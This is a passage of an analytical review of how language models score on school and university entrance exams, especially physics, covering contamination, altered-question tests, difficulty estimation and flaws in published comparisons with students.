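Brazil publishes every candidate's answers to the ENEM, which makes a more direct comparison possible. *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures* (Locatelli, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and MariTalk, a Brazilian model trained on Portuguese text, on the 2022 exam. The models took the version for candidates with impaired vision, which describes the images in words. They had to answer with a single token, so they could not write out any working first.

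On the 45 natural-science questions, GPT-3.5 scored 58%, GPT-4 71% and MariTalk 72%. The researchers divided students into eight groups by family background, and the groups' scores run from 24% for the poorest to 60% for the richest. The paper calls these scores average percentages of correct answers, but they are probably the share of questions on which a group's most popular answer was correct, which is not comparable with a typical student's score. All eight figures match a whole number of questions out of 45, such as 11 for the poorest group and 27 for the richest, once the percentages' decimals are cut off. Averages over many thousands of students wouldn't all match whole numbers of questions.

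The one-token rule probably lowered the models' scores most on questions that need calculation. In mathematics, GPT-4 got 23%, barely better than random guessing. The paper gives no separate results for physics.

The researchers measured the distance between each model's probabilities for the five options and the shares of students who chose them. GPT-3.5 was closest to the students in every subject, even though it was the weakest of the three models in natural science. This is probably because it was less certain: it gave its top option an average probability of 75%, compared with 90% for GPT-4. A large group of students almost never agrees on one answer, so a less certain model tends to be closer to them by this measure, whether or not it is uncertain about the same questions.

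The researchers also calculated how often each model would be expected to give the same answer as a particular student. For GPT-3.5, the student's accuracy explained about 89% of the variation in this expected agreement, and adding family background did not improve the prediction. Much of this relationship follows arithmetically from the scores, as it did with o3 and o4-mini on the Croatian papers.

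The published figures allow a rough check of whether GPT-4's answers matched students' answers more often than chance would predict. GPT-4 got about 68% of all 184 questions right. If a student got half of them right, and their errors were unrelated to GPT-4's, both would be right on 34% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on about 4%, so their answers would match on about 38%. The fitted line for GPT-4 gives a match of about 45%. The model's answers were therefore related to the students', though partly because both found the humanities easier than mathematics. Locatelli and colleagues conclude that the models' answers do not represent any group of Brazilian students.

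Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, asked whether models could stand in for students when examiners try out new questions. For this to work, a model should be more confident of the right answer on questions that more students get right. They tested 18 open models on 549 American school questions in reading, history and economics, and 504 reading questions for learners of English, but not on any physics questions.

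Large models tend to put nearly all their probability on one option, so the researchers first spread the probabilities out to match the students' answers as closely as possible. They tuned this adjustment on the same questions they used for the test, which should have made the models look more like the students than they were. Even so, the best correlations between models and students, on one set of reading questions, ranged from 0.32 to 0.56, and most of the others were weaker. On some history questions for nine- and ten-year-olds, the correlation was negative, so the models tended to be more confident where children did worse. The models were far more similar to one another than to people.

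The models were also bad at predicting which wrong options students would choose. Säuberli and colleagues compared them with a crude rule that gives the right answer the same probability on every question and divides the rest equally among the wrong options. Only a few very large models came significantly closer to the students' answers than this rule, and only on one set of reading questions.

The Brazilian students who chose narrower tyres for the tractor had a misconception about pressure, which would likely affect their answers to other pressure problems. A model may well be able to apply the rule and still lose the point by misreading the question. If so, its mistake would be little help in predicting how it would do on other pressure problems.

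### Models as judges of difficulty

In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) tested whether ten models could predict how hard students find exam questions. A model might do this without finding the same questions hard itself, just as a physics teacher can often predict a class's mistakes without making them. The models rated 1,031 ENEM questions from 2017 to 2022 on a scale of 1 to 10, and the researchers compared these ratings with the official difficulties, which are based on students' answers.

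With the best prompt for each model, the rank correlation between its ratings and the official difficulties ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. For the 263 natural-science questions, the best combination of model and prompt reached 0.40, which accounts for only about 16% of the variation in the ranking. Such a model would be somewhat useful for sorting many draft questions, but it would often put two questions in the wrong order.

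The models also rated the questions easier than they were. OpenAI's o3 was off by about three points on average, GPT-4o by nearly two, and most of the others by about one. Three points correspond to two units of difficulty in the item-response formula, or roughly two standard deviations of student ability. Giving every question the average rating would have produced a smaller typical error (1.19 points) than any of the ten models did with its best prompt (1.40 to 2.25 points).

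About half of the natural-science questions had figures or tables, which the models received only as written descriptions. The researchers deliberately left some mistakes in these descriptions and translated everything into English. The results may therefore underestimate how well a multimodal model could do with the original pages.

Stronger models still misjudge how hard questions are for students. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger models agreed more with one another about difficulty, but their estimates differed systematically from students' experience. The models had trouble setting aside what they knew to imitate a weaker student. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), a study of a reading and writing test, OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4 also tended to underestimate difficulty, and the older GPT-4.1 gave the most accurate ratings.

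These studies matter to exam writers who want to use models to create questions. They are only indirect evidence about how models solve questions, because a model could do badly on the same questions as students and still predict poorly which ones students find hard.

### Scoring higher than students

A model can beat students on an exam without solving the problems the way they do. *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (Tschisgale, Maus and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on both points. The researchers chose six mechanics problems from the German Physics Olympiad that needed few or no figures. They collected 20 solutions to each problem from each of five setups, 600 in all. Four setups used GPT-4o with different prompts, and the fifth used o1-preview, an early reasoning model. One researcher marked all the solutions with the Olympiad's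 mark schemes, and a second marked a tenth of them. On that tenth, their scores differed on average by 4.5% to 15.2% of the available points, depending on the problem.

The researchers calculated exam totals by combining one randomly chosen solution for each problem, and repeated this 100,000 times. They did the same with the participants' solutions because the problems came from different years and stages. GPT-4o's average was 0.87 to 1.25 standard deviations above the participants' average, depending on the prompt, and o1-preview's was 2.28 above it.

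The direction of this result is clear, but the method exaggerates its size. Each artificial participant combines scores from up to six people. A real student who is good at one problem tends to be good at the others, so real totals would be more spread out. If the six problems had equal variances and the scores on any two had a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation of real totals would be about 1.6 times as large, and the models' lead would look smaller relative to that spread. Combining different people's scores also removes the link between solving the hard problems and solving the easy ones, which is what makes a real student's mark predictive.

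The results for single problems avoid this issue. In the table below, the difficulty column gives the researchers' own estimates, and "higher" means a statistically significant lead over the participants.

| Problem | Difficulty (1–3) | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall on an exoplanet | 1.0 | Higher | Higher |
| Pulling a sled | 1.5 | Higher | Higher |
| Helicopter on Mars | 2.0 | No clear difference | Higher |
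| Capsizing iceberg | 2.0 | No clear difference | Higher |
| Insect hunting (Doppler effect) | 2.5 | Mostly no clear difference | No clear difference |
| Rockets and satellites | 3.0 | Higher | Higher |

GPT-4o beat the participants on the two easiest problems and on the hardest one, but not clearly on those in between. The rocket problem came near the end of a timed exam, so the students may have run out of time. The models had no time limit, and each solution started from a fresh session.

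Contamination may also have helped, since four of the six problems had been public, with solutions, before the models' training data ended. The exceptions were the sled problem, where the models earned nearly full marks, and the insect problem, where they had no clear lead. So the models could do well on an unpublished problem, but two are too few to estimate their advantage without contamination.

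The models' scores varied less than the participants', which Tschisgale and colleagues take as a sign of more consistent performance. But the participants' scores came from many different people, while each set of 20 solutions came from one model answering the same problem repeatedly. A fairer comparison would be with one student who solved the problem 20 times without remembering the earlier attempts.

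The written solutions show more about how the models worked. In the helicopter problem, the lift is proportional to the density ρ of the atmosphere and the square of the rotor's frequency *f*. To hover, the helicopter needs a lift equal to its weight, so ρf² must be proportional to the local gravitational acceleration *g*. This gives

f(Mars) / f(Earth) = √[(g(Mars) / g(Earth)) × (ρ(Earth) / ρ(Mars))].

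GPT-4o usually calculated *g* on Mars correctly but left it out of the final equation. Some solutions set the lift on the two planets equal, while others assumed that the helicopter weighs the same on both. Because *g* is 3.7 m/s² on Mars and 9.8 m/s² on Earth, either error makes the required frequency about 1.6 times too high. The researchers note that a careful student might at least have wondered why the problem asked for a number that the solution never used.

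GPT-4o made a similar mistake with the iceberg. It correctly calculated how much of the ice was under water but often ignored the result when calculating the energy released by capsizing. The researchers compare treating each part separately like this to how novices solve problems, so some of the models' failures look human. o1-preview usually connected the parts correctly, but neither model accounted for the energy of the displaced water. Both also failed to work out how air molecules bounce off a cone-shaped rocket tip, in a problem on which they otherwise outscored the participants.

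Another common fault was stating an advanced formula without deriving it. In the helicopter problem, all 20 of o1-preview's solutions earned 9 points out of 10. No solution by either model earned full marks, mostly because the models assumed the formula for lift instead of deriving it from the mass of gas that the rotor pushes down. Some students earned all 10 points.

In the insect problem, some of the lowest marks went to o1-preview solutions with the correct final result. They used an accurate approximation for a double Doppler shift but didn't explain where it came from, so they got almost no credit for the derivation. An examiner who sees this gap in a student's script may reasonably suspect that the student memorised the formula and couldn't derive it. When the researchers asked o1-preview to explain the formula, it gave a clear and correct derivation that would have earned full marks.

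## Tests run within days of a new exam

The models' lead in the German olympiad comparison may be partly due to memorization, since most of the problems were already public. Testing models on a new exam removes most of that doubt. If a company finished a model in April and students sat the exam in June, the model can't have trained on it.

This argument depends on when the company finished the model, so the test doesn't have to be run soon after the exam. Someone who keeps a copy of an open model, which anyone can download and run, can give it the June paper three years later with the same protection. Speed matters more with commercial chatbots, because companies keep changing them and many can search the web.

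### What the date does not rule out

Web search is the most direct way for answers to leak to a model, since worked solutions often appear online within hours of an exam. The tester can prevent this by blocking search.

A silent update can also undo the protection, because the chatbot may then be newer than the exam without the tester knowing. Dated version names help. For example, GPT-4-0314 is the version of GPT-4 from 14 March 2023.

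Testing a model soon after an exam is released can't rule out that it trained on older questions that closely resemble the new ones. Exam boards write to the same syllabus every year, so a question about a crate pulled along a rough floor can return as one about a sledge on snow, with different numbers. Students also practise on such questions, and this is accepted as fair preparation. But a good mark on a new paper shows only that the model didn't copy the answers to those exact questions. It could still rely heavily on familiar types of problem, which testers can check more directly by altering the questions.

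### China before 2025

The usual starting point for the gaokao is GAOKAO-Bench, a set of 2,811 questions from the 2010 to 2022 exams. In *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models on GAOKAO Benchmark*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested that year's leading models on them. Two teachers marked each written answer, and the researchers averaged their marks. The physics part has 64 multiple-choice questions, which can have more than one correct option, and 47 written ones. The last column below combines the two scores using the researchers' weights for a physics exam, 44 points for multiple choice and 66 for written work.

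| Model | Multiple choice, % | Written, % | Combined, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 55.5 | 56.7 | 56 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 50.8 | 47.1 | 49 |
| ERNIE-Bot (Baidu) | 35.9 | 33.5 | 34 |
| ERNIE-Bot-turbo (Baidu) | 32.0 | 23.2 | 27 |
| GPT-3.5 | 41.1 | 16.9 | 27 |

In their discussion, Zhang and colleagues write that GPT-4 scored less than 40% in mathematics and physics, but their tables show that it got about half the points in physics. They may have meant chemistry instead of physics, since GPT-4 scored 28.5% and 35% on the written chemistry questions. Readers who use the 40% figure as a baseline for physics will overestimate the progress since 2023.

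Because these exams were old, Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on the multiple-choice and similar questions from the June 2023 exam. Across all subjects, the March version of GPT-4 fell from 72.2% to 69.8% and the June version from 71.6% to 71.0%. Four smaller Chinese models lost between 2.6 and 6.7 points. The researchers attribute these drops to normal differences in difficulty, which is plausible for GPT-4. The evidence from the smaller models is weaker because two of them are Baichuan2 models, which were released in September 2023 and could have been trained on the new exam.

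A year later, GPT-4o earned only 33% and 28% on the two new physics papers that Lei and colleagues used in GAOKAO-Eval. These scores were some 20 points below GPT-4's on the old papers, although GPT-4o was the newer and generally stronger model. The choice of questions is a more likely cause than GPT-4 having memorised the old papers, because GPT-4 lost far less on the new questions of 2023. GAOKAO-Bench has only 64 multiple-choice questions in physics, against 150 in biology, although physics papers of that period had more of them than biology papers. Many physics questions must be missing, most likely those with figures, whereas the 2024 papers kept their figures.

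### A company tests its own model in 2025

In June 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, gave that year's gaokao papers from Shandong province to five reasoning models, including its own. *Introduction to Techniques Used in Seed1.6* (ByteDance Seed, 2025), which announces the new model, uses the exam to show that it can handle unfamiliar questions. The company had an obvious interest in a good result, but it took some care over the marking. Software marked the closed questions and people checked the marks. Two experienced gaokao markers graded the anonymized open answers, and ByteDance put the grading details online.

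Seed1.6-Thinking came second on the science track with 648 points out of 750. That total covers Chinese, mathematics, English, physics, chemistry and biology, and includes full marks for English listening, which ByteDance assumed for every model. ByteDance describes physics as a particular strength of the model, but this can't be checked from the total because physics carries only 100 of the 750 points.

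Four of the five models predate the exam, which Shandong's students sat from 7 to 10 June 2025, so they could not have been trained on it. The version names of three contain dates: 16 April for OpenAI's o3, 28 May for DeepSeek R1 and 5 June for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic released the fourth, Claude Sonnet 4, in May. The fifth, Seed1.6, belongs to ByteDance, which also ran the test. The version ByteDance offered its customers is numbered 250615, which appears to mean 15 June 2025, five days after the last paper. ByteDance is unlikely to have trained it on the exam in so short a time, but the date alone doesn't rule this out.

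Image quality had a large effect on scores. ByteDance used unofficial online copies of the exam papers, some with blurred diagrams. When the team later repeated the biology and chemistry tests with sharper images, Seed1.6-Thinking gained about 30 points, bringing its total to 676. The team didn't repeat physics, so the poor copies may have lowered the model's physics mark too. The new total can't fairly be compared with the other models' first results. DeepSeek R1 had a different disadvantage, because it received only the text of the questions.

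ByteDance Seed also used JEE Advanced, an entrance exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry for India's institutes of technology. The models received the questions as images and answered each one five times. Wrong answers lost points under the official rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Seed1.6-Thinking both scored high enough to rank among India's top ten candidates, which required 317 points. Gemini did especially well in physics and chemistry, while Seed1.6-Thinking got every mathematics question right in all five rounds. The repeated rounds make this result less subject to chance than the single gaokao run. But students sat JEE Advanced in May, before the June versions of Seed1.6 and Gemini came out.

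### Eight models in Guangdong, June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the day Guangdong province released its students' marks, the Guangzhou newspaper *Yangcheng Evening News* (羊城晚报) published marks for eight chatbots. *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评* (羊城晚报, 2026) describes the test, which the newspaper's education institute ran. The models, in order of their physics-track results, were Claude Opus 4.8, iFlytek's Spark X2, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Doubao 2.1 Turbo, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max and GLM-5.2.

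Claude and Spark tied for first place with 708 points out of 750. All the models ran with the same prompt and at the highest reasoning setting, and the testers took each model's first answer without follow-up questions or corrections. Two senior teachers marked the written answers independently, without knowing which model had produced them. If the newspaper means two teachers in total rather than two per subject, they must have marked some papers outside their own field.

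The 708 points again cover six subjects, but they set a loose lower limit on the physics mark. Each winner lost 42 points overall, including at least three on the Chinese composition, where the best mark of any model was 57 out of 60. Even if all the other lost points came from physics, each winner would have scored at least 61 out of 100 in that subject. Their actual physics marks were probably much higher, because they likely lost points in other subjects too. Spark, for instance, lost two points on the last mathematics problem for using notation from university mathematics. According to the newspaper, physics and mathematics separated the models more than the languages did, especially in long problems with many steps.

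A student's 708 may not be directly comparable to a model's. Guangdong counts the raw mark in physics but converts chemistry and biology marks to a scale based on the candidate's rank. 羊城晚报 mentions no such conversion for the models.

The institute reconstructed the questions by comparing several versions circulating online, and it acknowledges that they may differ from the real ones. All eight models received the same text, so an error would not necessarily favour any of them. But in physics, one wrong exponent or missing label can make a question unsolvable or change its answer, and all eight would then lose marks that a student taking the real exam could have earned.

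The testers also ran the models in their ordinary web versions, and the newspaper doesn't mention blocking search. By the time it published the results, two weeks after the exams, solutions were easy to find. This doesn't mean that any model looked them up, but to rule that out, the testers would have had to switch search off or record the pages each model opened.

The newspaper wanted a story for results day. The article names no sponsor, though it praises Spark in more detail than Claude, which had the same total score.

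Both Chinese tests show that the first copies of an exam paper tend to be the worst, which is a drawback of testing early. A tester who has stored a fixed version of a model and blocked its access to search can wait for clean scans without losing the benefit of a new exam.

### Japan's Common Test

Japan's Common Test takes place over two days in January, and about half a million people apply to take it. LifePrompt, a Tokyo company, has given it to ChatGPT since 2024. The company advises clients on how to adopt AI, according to the Japanese education news site ReseMom (2025), so a chatbot that does better every year is good publicity for it. LifePrompt's partner in 2026 was the financial newspaper Nikkei, according to Bursa's *AI models outperform human candidates in Japanese university admissions* (2026).

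In January 2026, ChatGPT scored 97% across 15 entrance exam subjects, with full marks in nine. Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects* lists mathematics, chemistry, informatics, and politics and economics among them. The testers used GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had released in December, and blocked access to search engines so the model could not search for the answers online. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 91.4%, and human candidates averaged an estimated 58.1% in the same subjects.

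The reports don't give ChatGPT's physics mark, but it must be between 90% and 100%. Bursa lists physics among the models' strong subjects. ChatGPT's worst subject was Japanese, at 90%, so it must have scored at least 90% in physics. It could have scored 100%, since Kyodo News lists only four of the nine subjects in which it got full marks. This range places ChatGPT far above the average student, but is too wide for a comparison with another strong model.

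Neither Kyodo News nor Bursa specifies whether the testers gave the models page images, typed text or both. The models handled standard shapes and graphs well but lost points on world maps, so they must have had the figures in some form. School physics uses many more graphs than maps, which may partly explain why the models did well in it.

Kyodo News reports that the widely quoted scores for earlier years, 66% in 2024 and 91% in 2025, cover the subjects that applicants to one University of Tokyo programme, Human Sciences I, usually take. Bursa presents the same scores as the models' general average. The 2026 score for those subjects was also 97%. The programme leads mainly to law and politics, and its applicants seldom take the full physics paper, so the rise from 66% to 97% is hardly evidence about physics. For comparison with human applicants, bne IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through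 Japan’s university entrance exams* (2026) cites Kawaijuku, a large chain of prep schools, which estimated that 89% would give an applicant an even chance of admission to the programme.

The physics exam changed over these years. In *2025大学入試分析 理科*, a guide written mostly by Kawaijuku teachers, 本村, 西 and colleagues (2025) report that the 2025 exam had fewer questions and less text than the 2024 exam. It also had less numerical calculation and more work with symbols, and it dropped the questions written as a conversation, which had returned in 2024. In *2026大学入試分析 理科*, 吉田, 西 and colleagues (2026) report that the 2026 exam included a conversation about radiation and an experiment that used a smartphone as a measuring instrument. The 2025 exam might have been easier than the 2024 and 2026 exams for a model that was good with symbols but poor at reading experimental data, even if it was not easier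 for students.

LifePrompt and Nikkei also tested models on the University of Tokyo's entrance exam in 2026, working with Kawaijuku. It isn't a national exam, but it requires written solutions, which Kawaijuku's teachers marked. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores* names the three models as GPT-5.2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.5. All three came out before the end of 2025, and candidates sat the exam in February 2026. The results appeared only in late April, but the models still wouldn't have seen the exam beforehand as long as the companies didn't change them and search stayed off.

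Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026) reports that ChatGPT earned 503 of 550 points on the University of Tokyo's science track, 50 more than the best successful human candidate. It scored 120 out of 120 in mathematics, up from 38 a year earlier. In 2024 it failed all the university's entrance exams, according to Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities’ entrance exams*. The 503 points include the Common Test as well as the university's own papers, so they don't show how well ChatGPT did in written physics.

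### South Korea and the value of a controlled test

The recent South Korean tests cover mathematics and English, so they are useful here only for their methods. The most recent, *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (Jung, 2026), appeared on 20 November 2026, a day after students sat the exam. Jung, a reporter at *The Korea Times*, gave three chatbots 28 English reading questions and 46 mathematics questions and checked the answers against the official key.

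Claude Opus 5.5, a paid model on a high reasoning setting, got all 74 right. The free version of Perplexity got 71, and free ChatGPT got 60. Jung warns that this was not a controlled ranking, because the settings, timings and use of tools differed. Claude, for example, turned garbled pages into images and used Python code to check two answers.

Most of the lost points came from questions that the chatbots didn't answer. Perplexity skipped one question with a chart and one with a graph of a function because it couldn't read them reliably from the file. ChatGPT marked its answers to 12 of the 46 mathematics questions as unconfirmed and got 32 of the other 34 right, or 94%. An exam board would count all 46 questions, which lowers the score to 70%. The 94% is closer to a measure of ChatGPT's mathematical ability, though the 12 questions it avoided may also have been the hardest. Problems reading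 the file could lose a chatbot even more points on a physics exam full of circuits and graphs.

Perplexity is a search service, and the official answers were already public when Jung marked the test. Perplexity left two answers blank, which suggests that it hadn't found the key, since the key would have supplied both. This is weak evidence, but stronger than the score of 71 alone.

A year earlier, a team at Chungnam National University had set up a much better comparison, reported in *2026 대학수학능력시험 수학 영역에서의 대규모 언어 모델 평가* (Pyeon, Heo et al., 2025). The team digitised all 46 mathematics questions within two hours of their release in November 2025. They tested 24 models, varying the input (text, images, or text with figures) and the language of the prompt (Korean or English). Only GPT-5 Codex reached 100 points, with text input and a Korean prompt. Presenting the same questions in several forms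 let the team separate a model's mathematical ability from its ability to read the page, and the same design could be used for physics.

### What a rise between two years contains

When ChatGPT's score rises from one January to the next, the model has changed, but so has the paper, and often the procedure as well. The simplest way to separate these is to give last year's model this year's paper too. Write S(old, 2025) for the old model's score on the 2025 paper, and so on. Then

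S(new, 2025) − S(old, 2024) = [S(new, 2025) − S(old, 2025)] + [S(old, 2025) − S(old, 2024)].

The first bracket compares two models on the same paper, so it measures the improvement in the model. The second compares one model's scores on two papers, so it measures the effect of the new paper and any change in procedure. The Japanese scores rose by 91 − 66 = 25 points from 2024 to 2025. If the 2024 model would have scored 74% on the 2025 papers, a figure invented for this example, 17 points would come from the better model and 8 from easier papers or a better way of entering the questions. Without the 2024 model's real score on the 2025 papers, nobody can divide up the 25 points.

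The comparison works only in this direction. A model from before the 2024 exam can't have either paper in its training data. Giving the new model the 2024 paper is a weaker check, because by then the questions and solutions have been online for a year and could be in its training data.

Companies withdraw old commercial models, so a long series of tests also needs at least two open models that the testers can store and run again each year. A series that relied on ChatGPT alone would have made the 2025 AP Physics 1 exam look unusually hard, although DeepSeek did very well on it. Students' average score on each exam is a useful second measure of difficulty.

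Everything else about the test should stay the same, including the scan quality, prompt, reasoning setting, tools, number of attempts, marking rules and subjects. Japan added informatics to the Common Test in 2025, so even the 66% and the 91% may not cover the same subjects. To support a claim about physics, the testers need to publish the physics mark each year, with the number of points it is based on.

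The number of models tested also matters if the headline reports only the top score. Suppose eight equally good models take an exam, and luck varies their marks with a standard deviation of three points. On average, the best of the eight will score about four points above their shared true level. A tester who tries one model this year and eight the next can therefore report a gain of about four points when no model has improved.

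## What happens when exam questions are altered

Researchers test how much a model relies on familiar problems by changing one feature of a question while keeping the physics the same, then comparing the model's scores on the two versions. If the score drops by more than chance would explain, the model's performance depended on that feature.

### One circuit question, five changes

Here is a multiple-choice question that comes with a circuit diagram:

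*The figure shows a 12 V battery and three resistors of 2 Ω, 3 Ω and 6 Ω. What current does the battery supply? A 1.1 A, B 3.0 A, C 6.0 A, D 12 A*

In the diagram, the 3 Ω and 6 Ω resistors are in parallel, and the 2 Ω resistor is in series with the pair. The pair has a resistance of (3 × 6)/(3 + 6) = 2 Ω, so the total is 4 Ω and the current is 12/4 = 3.0 A. A candidate who treats all three resistors as being in series gets answer A, one who treats them all as being in parallel gets answer D, and one who leaves out the 2 Ω resistor gets answer C.

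| Change | Altered question | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| New numbers | 20 V, with 2 Ω in series with a parallel pair of 4 Ω and 12 Ω (answer 4.0 A) | Recall of the original result |
| Shuffled options | 3.0 A moves from B to D | Recall of the letter, or a habit of choosing certain letters |
| Right option replaced | "None of the others" takes the place of 3.0 A | Recognition of the right answer in the list |
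| Options removed | The candidate has to supply the current | Help from the options, including lucky guesses |
| Figure removed or described | The text stands alone, or a sentence explains how the resistors are connected | Use of the figure, or skill at reading it |

Most of these changes can affect more than intended. If the parallel resistors become 5 Ω and 7 Ω, the physics is the same but the arithmetic is more awkward. Replacing the correct answer with "none of the others" can reward a mistake. A candidate who wrongly averages the parallel resistors gets 12/6.5 = 1.8 A, which isn't on the list. In the original question, the missing answer is a sign to check the working, but in the altered one the candidate can choose "none of the others" and get the point.

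Removing the figure makes this question unsolvable, because the text doesn't say how the resistors are connected. A model that still does much better than chance on many such questions must be recalling them or guessing the usual arrangement. Describing the figure in words keeps the question solvable, but the phrase "in parallel" reveals something the candidate was supposed to see in the figure. Other questions can be solved without their figures. *OmniPhys* (2026), a benchmark built from Chinese teaching materials, therefore separates decorative figures from those that repeat the text and those that hold essential information.

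### New numbers, same physics

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *ABench-Physics*, tested how changing the numbers in 100 physics problems from textbooks, exam papers and other sources affected models' scores. A program produced three new versions of each problem, and answers had to be within 1% of the correct value. Across 15 models and settings, the average score fell by 22.5 percentage points, from 69% on the original problems to 47% on the altered ones. OpenAI's o3 had the largest drop, from 79% to 51%. The researchers conclude that models often rely on superficial pattern matching.

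However, the two scores follow different rules. A model got credit for an original problem by solving one version, but for an altered problem only by solving all three. Suppose a model always solves 40 of the 100 problems and has a 58% chance on each of the other 60, whatever the numbers. Its expected scores would be

40 + 60 × 0.58 ≈ 75 on the originals, and

40 + 60 × 0.58³ ≈ 52 on the altered problems.

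This imaginary model has memorised nothing, yet its scores almost match the 75% and 53% that Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved with reasoning. The average score on a single altered version would show how much of the drop comes from the new numbers, but Zhang and colleagues published only the all-or-nothing score.

The researchers had also reworded their original problems to reduce overlap with public text. DeepSeek R1 rewrote the scenarios and human reviewers paraphrased the questions, which makes simple recall less likely.

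Automatically changing the numbers in a question can also change the physics. In the crate problem, a force of 20 N pulls against 8 N of friction. If a program raises the friction to 25 N, the usual formula gives v² = −15, but a real crate would stay where it is.

In school mathematics, *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found a much smaller effect. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted 1,000 problems in their original form and with changes such as new names or numbers. When it reasoned in words, its score fell by only 1.3 percentage points. This shows that changing the numbers need not cause a large drop, but the result may not apply to physics exams because these problems are much easier than those in ABench-Physics.

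An alteration can also affect a model without changing its score. One question in *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) asks for the force that keeps a 2.0 kg object moving at 3.0 m/s in a circle of radius 1.0 m. The answer is mv²/r = 18 N. The question also gives an irrelevant detail, the temperature of the track wall, which the researchers set to 9, 18, 27 or 45 °C. Alibaba's model Qwen answered 6.0 N every time, the result of forgetting to square the speed. But the probability it assigned to the correct answer fell by a factor of about ten when the temperature was 18 °C, the same number as the correct answer. It is unclear from a single question how common this effect is.

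### Is the altered question equally hard?

A drop in score points to memorisation only if the altered question is well posed and as hard as the original. Even carefully matched questions can differ in difficulty. Liu, Murch and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Generation and Validation of Isomorphic Physics Problems with GenAI*, used AI under human supervision to write banks of mechanics problems, with each bank testing one concept in many different settings. They used 20 of these banks in three midterm exams for a class of more than 220 students. In five of the 20 banks, the problems differed significantly in difficulty.

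Even some of those 15 banks may contain problems of unequal difficulty that went undetected, because few students answered each problem. If 220 students each received one of a bank's ten problems, each problem would have only about 22 answers. A success rate of 60% would then have a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

Two problems from one bank show how differences can arise. In one, a traveller drags a backpack at constant speed with a known force, and students have to find its mass. In the other, a dog pulls a sled of known mass, and they have to find the force. If the pull is at an angle θ above the horizontal and the coefficient of friction is μ, both problems use

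F cos θ = μ(mg − F sin θ).

The dog problem takes an extra step of algebra because the force appears twice in this equation, while the mass appears only once. The problem also doesn't specify that the dog pulls upwards. The force is about 51 N for an upward pull and about 108 N for a downward one. Most students will imagine the rope sloping up from the sled, but the wording also allows a downward pull.

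In *Reliable isomorphic physics problem generation with large language models*, Wu and Ismaili (2026) built a similar system and tested it on 13 multiple-choice mechanics questions. Raters judged 89% of the new questions to be fully specified and ready to use. If 11% of the questions on an unchecked test were similarly faulty, a perfect candidate could lose up to 11 percentage points.

The best way to check whether altered questions are harder is to have people solve both versions. Suppose students average 60% on the original questions and 50% on the altered ones, while a model falls from 90% to 75%. In the Rasch formula, the students' results mean that the altered questions are about 0.4 units harder. That would lower the model's score to about 86%, leaving the other 11 points unexplained. This assumes that the changes add as much difficulty for the model as for students, which may not be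 true. If no students are available, experts can at least solve both versions and check that each has only one defensible answer.

### When the right option disappears

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers" in two sets of multiple-choice questions. One set comes from university entrance exams at UNED, Spain's national distance-learning university, and had never been public. *Bilingual Evaluation of Language Models on General Knowledge in University Entrance Exams* (2024) describes this set, which includes biology, biochemistry, computer science and mathematics but no physics. Psychology makes up 248 of its 1,003 questions. The other set, MMLU, is a public benchmark covering 57 subjects, including physics.

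On average, the 16 models lost half their original score on the entrance questions and 57% of it on MMLU. The losses varied widely between models. On the Spanish entrance questions, OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 93% to 79%, while the much older GPT-3.5 fell from 68% to 10%.

Random guessing among three or four options would have given GPT-3.5 a score of at least 25%, so missing knowledge can't fully explain its lower score. It must have avoided "none of the other answers", perhaps because exam writers often include such an option but seldom make it the correct one. For weaker models, the test therefore partly measures a bias against that option.

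The prompt also limited answers to a single letter, so models that don't reason before answering couldn't rule out the options one by one. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, lost the smallest share of their scores on the entrance questions.

For o3-mini, the loss depended heavily on the subject. These are its chance-corrected scores on the English versions:

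| Subject | Original, % | Right option replaced, % |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (entrance exam) | 98 | 98 |
| Literature (entrance exam) | 65 | 5 |
| College physics (MMLU) | 99 | 96 |
| High-school physics (MMLU) | 90 | 76 |
| Conceptual physics (MMLU) | 94 | 62 |

The likely reason is that in a calculation question, a model can work out the answer, see that it isn't listed, and confidently choose "none of the other answers". In a conceptual question, it has to judge every remaining statement false. Some of those statements may be partly true, and if the question asks for the best answer, the second-best option becomes defensible once the best is removed. The automatic filter checked only the answer options, so it could have let such questions through. The drop in conceptual physics may therefore reflect weaker understanding, poorer questions, or both.

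Sánchez Salido and colleagues also see signs of contamination. The drop was larger on the public questions than on the private ones, but the two sets cover different subjects. The researchers also write that models lost more in the original language of the questions than in translation, which would suggest that the models had seen the originals. However, their averages show a slightly larger loss in translation for both MMLU (58.4% against 56.9%) and the entrance questions (50.2% against 49.8%). They did not test people on either version, though they recommend doing so.

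Removing the answer options would show how much they help. *MMSciBench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared multiple-choice and open questions, but used different questions for each format. Its 3,206 physics questions come from Chinese schools, and teachers had rated all of them as difficult. Five models from 2024 averaged 62% on the multiple-choice questions and 31% on the open ones. They averaged 64% on questions without a figure and 32% on those with one.

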